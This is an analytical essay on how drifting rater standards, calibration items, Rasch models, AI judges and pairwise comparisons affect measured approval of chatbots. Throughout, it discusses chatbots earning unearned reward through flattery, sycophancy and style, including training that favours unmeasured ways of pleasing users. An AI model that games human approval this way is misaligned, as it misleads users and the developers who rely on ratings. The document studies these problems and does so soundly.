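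Training on return visits creates a different problem. Developers can use visits as a reward as easily as scores, even though a visit is not a judgment. In the British trial, the warm versions' lead in engagement shrank over time, while their lead in sadness at the end of the week grew. If sadness of this kind brings people back, a reward based on visits could keep strengthening warmth after ratings had stopped doing so, and the chatbot would look increasingly successful to its developer while its users enjoyed it less.

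It is still unclear whether people come back by choice. Participants were paid and followed a fixed schedule, so their attendance is weak evidence that they wanted to return. Kirk and colleagues ran a weekly task about willingness to continue with the study, but left the analysis for a separate paper. In the American trial, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than it was for people with the neutral chatbot. This difference appeared early and lasted for all three weeks, which suggests that the wish to return does not wear off quickly but does not show that it grows.

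### Whether the raters' standards changed

Ratings can fall because a chatbot has become less appealing or because the people rating it have become stricter. Both trials asked people to rate new conversations each time, so their trends can't distinguish between these explanations. The conversations may also have become duller. In the British trial, participants picked topics from a list of 25, and many probably chose the most interesting ones first.

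There is good evidence that standards drift in other kinds of judging. O'Connor and Cheema (2018) found in *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?* that judges on a television dance competition gave higher scores across 20 seasons, and that professors gave higher grades when they taught the same course repeatedly. The dancing and teaching might have improved, so the researchers also had people rate short stories in random order over two weeks. The ratings still rose. *Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier to Make*, from the Association for Psychological Science, attributes the increase to evaluation feeling easier over time.

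Other effects work in the opposite direction. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, a review of studies that ask people the same questions many times, reports that first answers tend to run high for no apparent reason, which can falsely suggest that opinions have declined. It adds that people may start to interpret a question differently after answering it often. First ratings of a chatbot can also carry over from other chatbots. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people's first-week views of an unfamiliar chatbot were often closest to their views of the AI companion they already had, and changed as they got to know the new one.

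As in an A/B test, drift that affects everyone equally does not distort the comparison between versions. Suppose participants in the British trial became more lenient by 0.1 points per session. The appeal of the warm versions would then have fallen by 0.27 per session instead of the measured 0.17, and the appeal of the cold ones would have risen by 0.09 instead of 0.19. The gap would still have shrunk by 0.36. The narrowing is therefore well supported, but the trial can't show how much of it came from boredom with warmth and how much from growing familiarity with coldness.

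Even the comparison could mislead if the chatbot changes people's standards. In the American trial, participants who had used the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those who had used the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), although they spent about as much time with other people. They may have begun to hold friends to the standard of a chatbot that always agreed. But their conversations with friends could also have changed, and the researchers did not rule this out by having everyone rate the same conversation.

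### A trial that could tell

A better trial would last about six months and randomly assign people to warm, ordinary or cold versions of the same chatbot. Every two weeks they would rate both their own chatbot and some calibration items, which here would be recorded answers from a different AI. The recordings never change, so any change in their average rating reveals a change in the raters. If the quality of the person's own chatbot also stays constant, then

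change in appeal = change in rating of own chatbot − change in rating of recorded answers.

A fall of 4 points in the rating of the person's own chatbot could then mean quite different things.

| Own chatbot | Recorded answers | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | The chatbot's appeal fell by 4 |
| −4 | −4 | Raters became stricter and its appeal stayed the same |
| −4 | +3 | Raters became more lenient and its appeal fell by 7 |

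If users of the warm chatbot lowered their ratings of the recorded answers more than users of the cold one did, the warm chatbot would have raised its users' standards.

The recordings bring back the mere-exposure problem, since people might come to like an answer because they had seen it several times. The researchers could rotate the material, as Zajonc did, so that each person saw a given answer only once but every answer was shown each fortnight to some randomly chosen participants. A group of people new to the study could rate a sample of the chatbots' conversations each month, without knowing when they took place, to check whether the conversations had become worse. To find out whether frequent rating itself lowers approval, half the participants could rate their chatbot only at the beginning, middle and end.

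Participants should be free to use the chatbot as much or as little as they like after the first month. The researchers could then compare each participant's visits with their ratings to see whether the people who enjoyed it less kept coming back.

The hardest part would be keeping people in the trial. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to artificial characters, and tried to survey them again about a year later. Only 439 responded, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. People who tire of a chatbot are probably more likely to leave, which would make the remaining ratings too high, just as average approval is too high when dissatisfied users don't click. The researchers would need to pay people to keep rating the recorded answers even after they stopped using their own chatbot, and to give that chatbot a final rating.

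## Whether anchored scales and calibration items keep approval steady

Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and attitudes, have worked with lenient and strict raters for decades. They treat leniency as a quantity they can estimate and subtract from scores. If this works for approval, developers can keep using scores from people whose standards drift, as long as they know by how much.

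Anchored scales should stop the standards from moving in the first place. Calibration items measure how far they have moved anyway.

### Giving each score a description

On an ordinary scale, each rater decides what a 4 means. A behaviourally anchored scale describes the observable behaviour that earns each score. For answers to programming questions, a 2 might mean that the code runs but fails on the user's own example, and a 4 that it works on the example but misses an unusual case. A generous rater could give the failing code a 4 only by claiming that it works on the example.

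The descriptions don't remove the reasons for leniency, though. An employer who doesn't want to harm a freelancer can choose a kinder description as easily as an extra star. *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences* (Yeates and McCray, 2024) reports that neither redesigned marksheets nor training has greatly reduced the differences between examiners in medical exams. That summary covers marksheets in general, so it is only indirect evidence about behavioural descriptions.

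King and colleagues (2004) took another approach with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of fictional people that respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. They wanted to compare surveys from different countries, where people may use the same words for different things. Chinese respondents, for example, rated their own say in government higher than Mexican respondents did. The order reversed once King and colleagues compared each self-rating with the same person's ratings of the vignettes.

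A developer could do the same with three example answers. The scores below are invented.

| | Weak example | Middling example | Strong example | New answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| June | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

New answers score a point higher in June, but they are level with the middling example in both months, so the rise isn't evidence of better work. This comparison holds even though the strong example was already at the top of the scale and couldn't rise with the others, because it requires only that raters keep the examples in order. Some detail is still lost at the top, since a new answer that scores 5 could be as good as the strong example or much better.

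The method assumes that people use the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for themselves (response consistency) and that everyone takes a vignette to describe the same level of the same quality (vignette equivalence). Both assumptions can fail with chatbots. Response consistency fails if users judge a reply written for them more kindly than an example written for a stranger. Vignette equivalence fails if an expert notices a bug in an example that a novice thinks is perfect.

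### Subtracting a rater's severity

The many-facet Rasch model, the standard statistical tool for this problem, puts answers and raters on one scale. It predicts how likely a rater is to give a score of k instead of the next score down:

log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = quality − severity − threshold_k.

Severity is the opposite of leniency, and each threshold is how hard it is to reach one score from the score below. Suppose an answer has quality 1.0, the rater has severity 0.2 and the threshold between 3 and 4 is 0.3. Subtracting the severity and threshold from the quality leaves 0.5, so the rater is e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely to give a 4 as a 3. If the rater's severity falls by 0.5, a 4 becomes e^1.0 ≈ 2.72 times as likely as a 3.

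The model can separate quality from severity only if different raters score some of the same work. Suppose one group scores all the answers from January and another scores all those from June. If the quality of every June answer and the severity of every June rater both rise by 1, the model predicts the same scores as before. No amount of data collected this way could show whether the June answers were better and their raters harsher.

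Calibration items are answers that raters score more than once, which makes it possible to measure drift in their scoring. Suppose raters gave one of these answers an average of 3.0 in January and 3.6 in June. The answer hasn't changed, so the 0.6 increase is drift. If new answers averaged 3.4 in January and 4.2 in June, drift accounts for 0.6 of the 0.8 rise, and something else accounts for the other 0.2.

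Subtracting 0.6 from the June scores before combining them with January's would also keep a reward model from favouring a newer chatbot's style just because the June raters were more generous.

The subtraction assumes that greater leniency raises every answer's rating by the same number of points. Even if a rater's severity falls by the same amount for all answers, as in the Rasch model, good answers gain fewer points because they have less room to rise. The next table shows this for a five-point scale with thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, when every rater's severity falls by 0.67.

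| Average score in January | Average score in June | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| 3.9 | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| 4.5 | 4.7 | 0.2 |

A developer who subtracted 0.6 from every rating would wrongly conclude that the best answers had got worse by 0.4. Fitting the Rasch model avoids this mistake, but it doesn't help if raters' severity changes unevenly, for example if they become more relaxed about tone but stay just as strict about arithmetic. The developer would then need calibration items for each topic and at several levels of quality.

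### Choosing the items to repeat

A few ratings of one repeated answer aren't enough to measure drift. If ratings vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, 100 ratings in each month give a standard error of √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.14 for the difference, so the estimated drift of 0.6 could be wrong by nearly 0.3 in either direction.

Raters also shouldn't know which items are repeats. Someone who recognises an answer may try to give it the same score as last time, which would hide the drift. A developer can mix the repeats with new work and spread them across many raters, so nobody sees the same one often.

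The choice of items can also make raters appear to drift when they haven't. Testing organisations often choose old papers for re-marking by their original scores, for example by taking equal numbers from each score. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* warns that the usual analysis of such samples can give seriously biased estimates of whether marking has become stricter. In the extreme case, a developer repeats only answers that received a 5 in January. Some of those scores were lucky, so the average will fall in June even if the raters haven't changed. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) finds that agreement rates can also mislead for this kind of sample, and that reweighting the scores fixes only part of the problem.

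Clicks from ordinary users are harder to calibrate than scores from paid raters, because a developer can't insert a recorded answer into a conversation about something else. Instead, the developer could keep an old version of the chatbot unchanged and always give it to a small, randomly chosen group of users. Changes in how often they click thumbs-up would then mostly reflect changes in the users. This calibration is imperfect, because the users may ask new kinds of questions and the old version's knowledge goes out of date.

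### How well the correction works with human examiners

Trained examiners' ratings seem to drift much less than customers' do. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, a summary by the scoring company Measurement Incorporated of research on a large school testing programme, reports that the marking of English essays became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The total effect was less than one point on tests whose scales spanned 432 to 582 points. The company has an interest in finding that professional scoring is stable, but the result also fits the idea that low marks drift upwards when giving them has unpleasant consequences for the rater, since these scorers presumably never have to face the students.

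Some raters drift and others don't. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, cites studies in which some raters kept the same severity over time and others changed gradually. Uto's model uses this by assuming that

severity now = severity in the previous period + a random change,

where the typical size of the change is different for each rater. A rater who scored only a few calibration items this week can then get a better estimate by drawing on last week's.

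Re-marking old work can also take fairly little work. In *Equating a Mixed-Format Test*, Liao and colleagues studied how to compare two versions of a test after the scoring of written answers had shifted. Using the old answers with their original scores led to large errors. When current scorers marked the old answers again, using one scorer worked about as well as using two. Results still tended to be too high for weak test takers and too low for strong ones.

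Yeates and McCray tested the correction for practical medical exams held at several sites, where each group of examiners sees only the students at its own site. To link the groups, exam organisers film a few students and ask all the examiners to score the films. In earlier exams, this method had revealed differences of 5.7% to 7.1% between groups, and in one exam the correction would have changed the pass or fail result for up to 16% of students, depending on the pass mark. But nobody knew the students' true abilities, so they couldn't tell whether the corrected scores were better.

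Yeates and McCray therefore simulated exams in which they set the true scores. When the examiners at two schools differed in severity by 20% of the scale, the correction reduced the error in students' scores by up to 71% and improved the scores of up to 93% of students. When the schools' examiners were equally strict on average, the correction helped very little or made the scores worse. The estimate of severity contains random error, and subtracting the estimate adds that error to every student's score. A developer should likewise correct for drift only if the estimated drift is clearly larger than its uncertainty.

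In the simulation, the school with stricter examiners also had better students, so both schools had the same average score before correction. Average approval could likewise stay flat while answers improve and raters become harder to please, and only a fixed item would reveal these changes.

In the simulation, each examiner was equally severe towards every student, apart from random error, so the correction was not tested on examiners who favoured a particular kind of student. Analyses of real exams often can't rule out such favouritism. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* applied the Rasch model to 142,030 marks from 1,259 examiners, and the model fitted reasonably well, but the software could not estimate interactions, such as one examiner being lenient only towards certain candidates. Flattery would produce this kind of interaction if it worked on some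 raters and not on others.

### Calibrating AI judges

Most recent work on calibration in AI concerns AI judges, which are easier to calibrate than people, who can get bored with repeated items or worry about giving offence. Results with AI judges show that the statistical methods work, but are weaker evidence about human approval.

An AI judge can change without warning when its provider updates it, so a developer who sees scores fall may not know whether the product got worse or the judge changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses this with a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. The current judge scores one of these calibration items after every few new answers. Changes in the product can't affect the fixed answers, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores shifts, the judge has changed.

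The difficulty is that someone who checks for a change after every item will eventually see one by chance. Repeating an ordinary significance test in this way gave false alarms in 75% of Li's simulated runs on chatbot answers in which nothing had changed. Li instead treats the evidence as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the gap has moved. Each calibration item multiplies the gambler's money by

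1 + λ · (original gap − current gap),

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the item arrives. (For bets in the other direction, the sign of the bracket is reversed.) If the judge hasn't changed, the average multiplier is exactly 1, and the probability that the money ever reaches 100 units is at most 1%. Li ran ten such bets at once, one in each direction for each of five aspects of quality, and raised an alarm if any of them reached 100. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 10%, however often the developer looks.

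Li tested the method on two real changes to a judge, with 60 runs per condition. In one, a newer and slightly more lenient model replaced the judge. With 200 calibration items and one rescored after every five new answers, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 items and one rescored after every 20 new answers, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each.

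The other change was an instruction to mark more strictly, which made the product look worse. The method correctly attributed this to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. This test is more convincing than the one with a more lenient judge, which could hardly have triggered the product alarm because that alarm responded only to falling scores. Too few calibration items can lead to the wrong diagnosis. With 50 items and a simulated strict judge, the method attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers because the product alarm went off first.

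Li notes that the method is weaker when a judge changes on only one topic, and that the human scores can go out of date. An answer that deserved a 4 when chatbots were worse might deserve a 3 now. If raters lower its score for that reason, a developer who treats the drop as unwanted drift and adds a point back will restore the outdated standard.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how much calibration improves individual scores. Twelve AI models marked 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and 11 of them also marked English essays. On the same Portuguese essays, the most lenient model's scores were on average 219 points higher than the most severe model's. The models' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who checked only correlations would not have noticed this difference.

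| Method of correction | Typical error in points |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Subtract average severity, from 10 essays | 167 |
| Subtract average severity, from 100 essays | 160 |
| Also adjust the spread of scores, from 100 essays | 154 |

Most of the error remained because the models and the human markers disagreed about which essays were better, and a constant correction cannot fix that. The human scores came from exam-practice websites and contain errors too. The correction improved averages much more. One model marked essays 133 points lower than the version it replaced, so an unchanged class would have seemed to decline sharply. Calibrating each version on 100 essays reduced the false decline to 0.1 points.

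So calibration is better suited to tracking a chatbot's average approval than to deciding whether a particular answer deserves a high reward. For the same reason, corrected scores can still put individual essays on the wrong side of a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600 points, one model that graded too harshly wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After correction, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

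Severity also didn't carry over from one setting to another. Between the Portuguese and English essays, the models' severity shifted by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations. The languages, students and tasks all differed, so the cause is unclear. But severity shifted nearly as much when the models gave the same Portuguese essays one overall score instead of scoring five skills separately. A developer who measures raters' leniency on coding questions therefore shouldn't use the result to correct their scores for emotional support, or even for coding questions scored on a new form.

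Sunkavalli also found evidence against the assumption of equal drift. On two of four sets of English essays, the models were harsher than human markers on good essays relative to weak ones. One of the other sets showed no such pattern, and the other showed the reverse. To keep lucky scores from skewing the comparison, Sunkavalli grouped the essays by one human's marks and compared the models' marks with a second human's.

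Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found something similar when they used the Rasch model to compare nine AI models with people who had rated hateful comments. The models put the comments in nearly the same order as the people did (correlation 0.92). But compared with people, the models had a much higher bar for saying that a comment dehumanised its target or called for violence than for milder judgements, such as whether it was insulting. Subtracting a single number for each model would not remove this difference.

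### What a fixed answer cannot detect

Calibration items work because they are fixed answers that the chatbot cannot change. For the same reason, they can't detect anything that the chatbot puts only into its new answers. If new answers gain 0.6 points because they contain more flattery, the scores of the calibration items stay the same, and the correction counts the whole gain as quality.

| What changed between January and June | Fixed answer | New answers | Rise after correction |
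|---|---|---|---|
| Raters became 0.6 more lenient | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |
| New answers got better by 0.6 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| New answers gained 0.6 from flattery | 0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Users got used to praise and marked plain answers 0.3 lower | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |

The second and third rows are identical, so the developer couldn't tell them apart with any number of calibration items. In the last row, the correction creates inflation that wasn't in the raw scores. New answers are no better and score no higher, but the developer records an improvement because using the chatbot has led people to rate plainer answers lower. Li's argument that only a change in the judge can affect the calibration items' scores still holds, but here the chatbot caused that change. This can happen whenever the people who rate a chatbot also use it regularly.

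Calibration items reveal influence that affects the ratings of all answers. If a pleasant conversation puts people in a good mood and they rate every answer more generously, their ratings of the fixed answers will rise too.

The Rasch model has the same blind spot. With influence included, its right-hand side becomes

quality + influence − severity − threshold_k.

Raising an answer's influence by 0.5 and lowering its quality by 0.5 does not change the model's predictions. An analyst might notice flattery that worked on only some raters, because their scores for flattering answers would be higher than the model predicted, but flattery that worked equally well on everyone would fit the model perfectly.

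An anchored scale may do better here because it affects how people judge the new answer itself. A rater who has to choose between descriptions of how well the code runs has less freedom to reward failing code because the answer compliments the user's question. This argument rests only on how the scale works, and the benefit would probably be smaller for advice or emotional support, where the descriptions would have to be vaguer.

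### Pairs with and without flattery

To measure influence, a developer could add a flattering sentence to a copy of each calibration item and randomly give each rater either the original or the copy, as in the experiment on praise proposed earlier. The difference between the average scores would estimate how much the flattery raises a score.

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) used such pairs to study style in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. They found that reward models scored a sentence higher if it contained the phrase "rather than", although two experienced researchers found about one in ten uses of the phrase in recent papers annoying. Pairs like these can therefore reveal when a reward model gives unearned reward. The test did not involve flattery, and so far we can only reason about how the method would work with flattery and human raters.

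Suppose a flattering sentence adds 0.4 points, as measured from the pairs, and the share of new answers with such a sentence rose from 20% in January to 70% in June. Flattery then accounts for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points of the rise in average scores. In the earlier example, the average score of new answers rose by 0.8 points, of which 0.6 was drift. Flattery would explain all of the remaining 0.2, which looked like better work.

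An estimate from recorded conversations is likely to be too low, since praise for a stranger's essay probably pleases a rater less than praise for their own. The developer could get a more realistic estimate by removing flattering sentences from a random sample of live answers before users see them. By the rule used earlier, detecting a difference of 0.2 points when ratings have a standard deviation of 1 takes about 16 · (1 / 0.2)² = 400 ratings of each version.

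Flattery is simple to remove by deleting a sentence only when it is separate from the content. If a chatbot tells users that a bad plan is sound, there is no plain version with the same content. The pairs also measure only the kinds of flattery the developer thought to include. If the developer subtracts 0.4 from the reward of every answer that contains a compliment, training will favour ways of pleasing the user that the pairs didn't cover, such as leaving out a criticism.

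## Whether relative rankings resist inflation

Calibration corrects scores after raters' standards have moved. Relative rankings avoid the problem because raters give no scores and only pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. A rater who has become more generous likes both answers more, so the choice stays the same.

Comparisons also prevent raters from sparing everyone a bad rating, as employers on the freelance marketplace could. A rater who has to choose between two answers must rank one below the other.

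### What a comparison cancels

The standard model of such choices is the one Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score s, and the probability that answer A beats answer B is

P(A beats B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

As in reward model training, only the difference between the two scores matters, so leniency that raises both by the same amount cancels out.

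The two answers from the first section, with true quality 3.0 and 3.4, show the extent of this protection. The table assumes one point on the rating scale equals one unit of s.

| Case | Better minus weaker, on a five-point scale | How often the better answer wins a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No inflation | 0.4 | 60% |
| Every rater 1 point more lenient | 0.4 | 60% |
| Every rater 2 points more lenient | 0 | 60% |
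| Flattery worth 0.6 in the weaker answer only | −0.2 | 45% |

Rankings beat ratings in the third row. Both answers have reached the top of the five-point scale, but a rater who compares them can still see which is better. In the last row, rankings and ratings both fail because flattery changes the difference between the answers.

Collecting more comparisons makes a developer more confident in the wrong ranking. With 100 comparisons, the better answer's win rate of 45% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the developer would see that either answer could be ahead. With 10,000, the margin is about 1 point, and the developer would be nearly certain that the flattering answer is better. A reward model that fits these choices gives the flattering answer 0.2 more reward than the better one. In an earlier example, a lead of that size raised the share of flattering answers from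 30% to 76%.

Comparisons solve the problem of pooling January's scores with June's, because a rater who sees both models' answers side by side applies the same standard to both.

Bradley-Terry scores measure how consistently people prefer an answer, not how much better it is. Suppose 90% of raters prefer an answer without a typo to the same answer with one. The score difference is log(90/10) ≈ 2.2. If another answer contains a serious factual error that many raters miss, so that only 60% prefer the correct version, the difference is log(60/40) ≈ 0.4. A model trained on these scores would gain about five times as much reward from fixing the typo as from fixing the error. Slight flattery could likewise earn a large reward if it pleased nearly every rater.

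### How consistent people are when they compare

*A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) gives the usual practical argument for comparisons over ratings. People need careful training before they can use a rating scale, and even then one person's use of it can shift from day to day. For one well-known set of image-quality ratings, researchers collected scores in seven sessions and then had to run eight more experiments to put the sessions on a common scale.

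The best recent test of consistency is *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings on qualities such as composition and brush technique. Five experts judged each category of painting, all on the same images, both by scoring them from 1 to 5 and by choosing between pairs. The researchers then turned each expert's judgments into a ranking and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.

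Comparisons kept their advantage over scores in control tests with equal numbers of judgments. Without these tests, comparisons could have looked more reliable than they are, because the experts made 45,900 of them and gave only 3,750 scores. Comparisons also did better in 14 of 15 combinations of category and quality, and the gap tended to be larger for more subjective qualities.

Agreement among raters is good evidence that their judgments contain less noise, but it doesn't show that the raters were influenced less. If flattery works on everyone, it makes raters agree more. This experiment couldn't test that because the raters judged paintings, which don't flatter them.

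### Whether comparing gives flattery more weight

Comparisons might even make people or machines more sensitive to flattery. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four open-weight AI judges, two Llama models from Meta and two Qwen models from Alibaba. Each judge first chose between two answers. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more sycophantic without changing its facts, and the judge chose again.

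| Change to the losing answer | Judge switched to it when comparing | Judge switched to it when scoring from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| More wordy | 35.2% | 9.25% |
| More sycophantic | 34.9% | 9.7% |

The judges' use of ties helps explain the difference. In a second test, the judges had to assess only whether answers followed the prompt's formatting instructions, and both answers followed all of them. The judges gave both answers the same score 85–93% of the time, but when comparing the answers they called a tie only 2–7% of the time, although their instructions allowed it. When a judge picks a winner between two equally good answers, its choice can only depend on something irrelevant to their quality.

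Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on a leaderboard in a more assertive tone. Those models climbed sharply when the ranking was based on comparisons, but moved less when it was based on scores.

These rates probably don't carry over to people, because the experiment had no human judges. An AI judge that gives nearly the same verdict each time it sees a pair will switch once a small advantage is enough to change its preference. People are less consistent, so the same advantage would shift the win rate by a few points and leave most individual choices unchanged. The "sycophantic" rewrites were also mild, since the instructions asked for a polite, accommodating and encouraging tone. Telling users that they are right could have a different effect. The rewriting model may also have made some answers clearer, in which case part of the switching was justified.

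The low rate for scores also has a drawback, because a judge that gives both answers a 6 despite an irrelevant difference in tone would also miss a small real difference in quality. But the judges still scored answers that broke the formatting instructions below correct ones, even when the bad answers sounded assertive. Their comparisons became much less accurate when the bad answers sounded assertive, especially if the bad answer had broken only one or two of three instructions.

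Wu and Aji found a related problem in *Style Over Substance*, where crowd workers, experts and AI models compared deliberately flawed answers. The judges viewed answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. This shows that comparing answers doesn't make people attend to substance, but it doesn't show whether they would have done better by scoring each answer separately.

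### When ratings and rankings disagree

If scoring answers and comparing them measured the same thing, a person who scored one answer above another would also choose it in a comparison. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, checked this on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot. People scored each answer from 1 to 7 and, independently, compared the answers in each pair. The scores and comparisons conflicted on about 59% of pairs.

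The two methods conflict less than that figure suggests. They picked opposite winners on only 14.2% of pairs. On another 45%, one method produced a tie and the other a winner.

Much of the rest could be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also checked how often one person's comparison matched the majority of three others, counting half a match when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, ratings matched rankings 40.6 + 45/2 ≈ 63% of the time. So ratings and rankings disagreed about as often as one person and the majority did.

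The choice between scores and comparisons still mattered for training. The team trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. They measured how often the picked answers beat those of an older OpenAI model.

| How people judged the result | Improvement from training on scores | Improvement from training on comparisons |
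|---|---|---|
| By comparing answers | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| By scoring answers | 5 points | 4.3 points |

Training on comparisons looks twice as good when people judge the result by comparing, but slightly worse when they judge it by scoring. A developer who trains and tests with comparisons would therefore overestimate the benefit. Flattery could cause the same error if it appealed to people mainly when they compare, because the test would reward the same flattery that training had rewarded.

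### A choice among three assistants

The most direct evidence on what people choose comes from Ibrahim and colleagues, who ran a separate experiment alongside their three-week trial. Each of 500 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on and discussed it briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant. The assistants were unlabeled and appeared in random order. Participants then chose the one they would most want to keep talking to.

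People chose the sycophantic assistant 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Neither the topic of conversation nor which assistant they had met first made a significant difference.

This result counts against the hope that flattery works only when people have nothing to compare it with. The 500 participants were discussing their own problems and had the alternatives in front of them, and they still mostly chose the assistant that agreed with them. In Yu and Rau's experiment, people who read replies with several levels of validation did trust the gushing ones less than the measured ones, but they were reading about strangers' conflicts.

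People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the others to say they chose it because it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant more often said that its advice was the most objective.

The question was about continuing a conversation, so the 54.6% did not necessarily think the sycophantic answers were best. Someone might enjoy talking to one assistant and trust another with a difficult decision. But a developer who records which of two chatbots a user keeps talking to is measuring the same preference, and training on those choices would reward agreement.

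Asking a narrower question may help more than changing the format. In another of their experiments, 391 people discussed a problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant and rated the support it gave. The sycophantic one scored about half a standard deviation higher for emotional support and almost three-quarters higher for validation and recognition of strengths, but there was no significant difference for practical advice and new perspectives. Flattery earned almost no reward on those last two measures, even though absolute ratings are supposed to be the weaker method. Nobody has shown that a comparison with an equally narrow question ("Which gave more practical advice?") would do as well, but it seems worth testing before abandoning either format.

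### How public leaderboards adjust for style

Public leaderboards are the largest record of people's preferences between chatbots. The best known is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where visitors enter a prompt, see two anonymous answers and vote for one. It ranks models by their Bradley-Terry scores.

The research group that ran the site noticed in 2024 that some small models ranked suspiciously high. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the analysis of length and layout mentioned earlier, the group measured each stylistic difference between two answers relative to their total, so that

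length difference = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

An answer of 520 tokens (the word fragments that models process) then counts as about 2% longer than one of 500, while an answer of 40 tokens counts as 33% longer than one of 20. The group put these differences on a common scale and estimated how much each affected votes between equally strong models.

| Feature | Effect on the log-odds of winning |
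|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 |
| Lists | 0.031 |
| Headings | 0.024 |
| Bold text | 0.019 |

One unit of extra length on this scale raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. Before the group also accounted for length, lists seemed much more important, with an effect of 0.111, but answers with lists mostly won because they were longer.

The adjusted ranking removes the part of each model's score that is due to style. The first-place model kept its position, but Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

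Tone also affected votes. For Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a later extension of the method, an AI model sorted answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, with 54% of the votes. Arena suggests that some users had asked the chatbot to insult them for fun. Adjusting for tone and emojis as well as layout lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the rank of the drier Claude 3.7.

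As with length and layout, ordinary votes can't separate the influence of tone from real quality, so the adjustment may take away credit that a model has earned. The right adjustment also depends on the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena returned its search leaderboard to unadjusted scores in August 2025 because style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chat. Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the adjustment, which is sensible when nobody knows how much of the style effect reflects real quality.

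Factors unrelated to the answer also influence votes. In 2026, Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. It found that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. It added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry model. Scale AI's rival leaderboard, described in its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), adjusts for each answer's length, formatting and loading time.

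A developer could do the same when training a reward model, by fitting the style terms together with the reward and then ignoring them when scoring new answers. This would remove the reward for listed features, such as length or emojis, but not for any others. Arena expanded its own list because models were appealing to people in ways the first version didn't measure. None of its features measures whether an answer agrees with the user. Adding one would be harder than counting headings, because an answer should get credit for agreeing when the user is right.

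Developers can also raise a model's rank without changing how it writes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how companies tested models privately on Arena and reported only some of the scores. If a company tests ten equally good versions and publishes the best result, luck alone will raise the published score by about 1.5 standard errors on average. Since September 2025, Arena has labeled an anonymously tested model's score preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after its release. New votes remove this luck from the score, but they don't remove the advantage of a style that voters reliably like.

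### Limits on A grades at Harvard and Princeton

Universities have tried to stop grade inflation with limits and rankings. In May 2026, Harvard's faculty voted to cap the number of A's in each course at 20% of the students plus four, and to use students' percentile ranks within courses when awarding internal honours.

A cap limits how many students can get the top grade, but it doesn't rank the students within that group or those below it. An instructor with 100 students can still give 24 A's and 76 A-minuses. A percentile rank compares every student with the rest of the course, and it stays the same however generous the instructor is.

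A cap on A's also lets the instructor give none at all if the whole class does badly, whereas a ranking always puts somebody first.

The extra four A's make a big difference in small courses.

| Students in the course | Maximum number of A's | Share of the class |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 100 | 24 | 24% |
| 400 | 84 | 21% |

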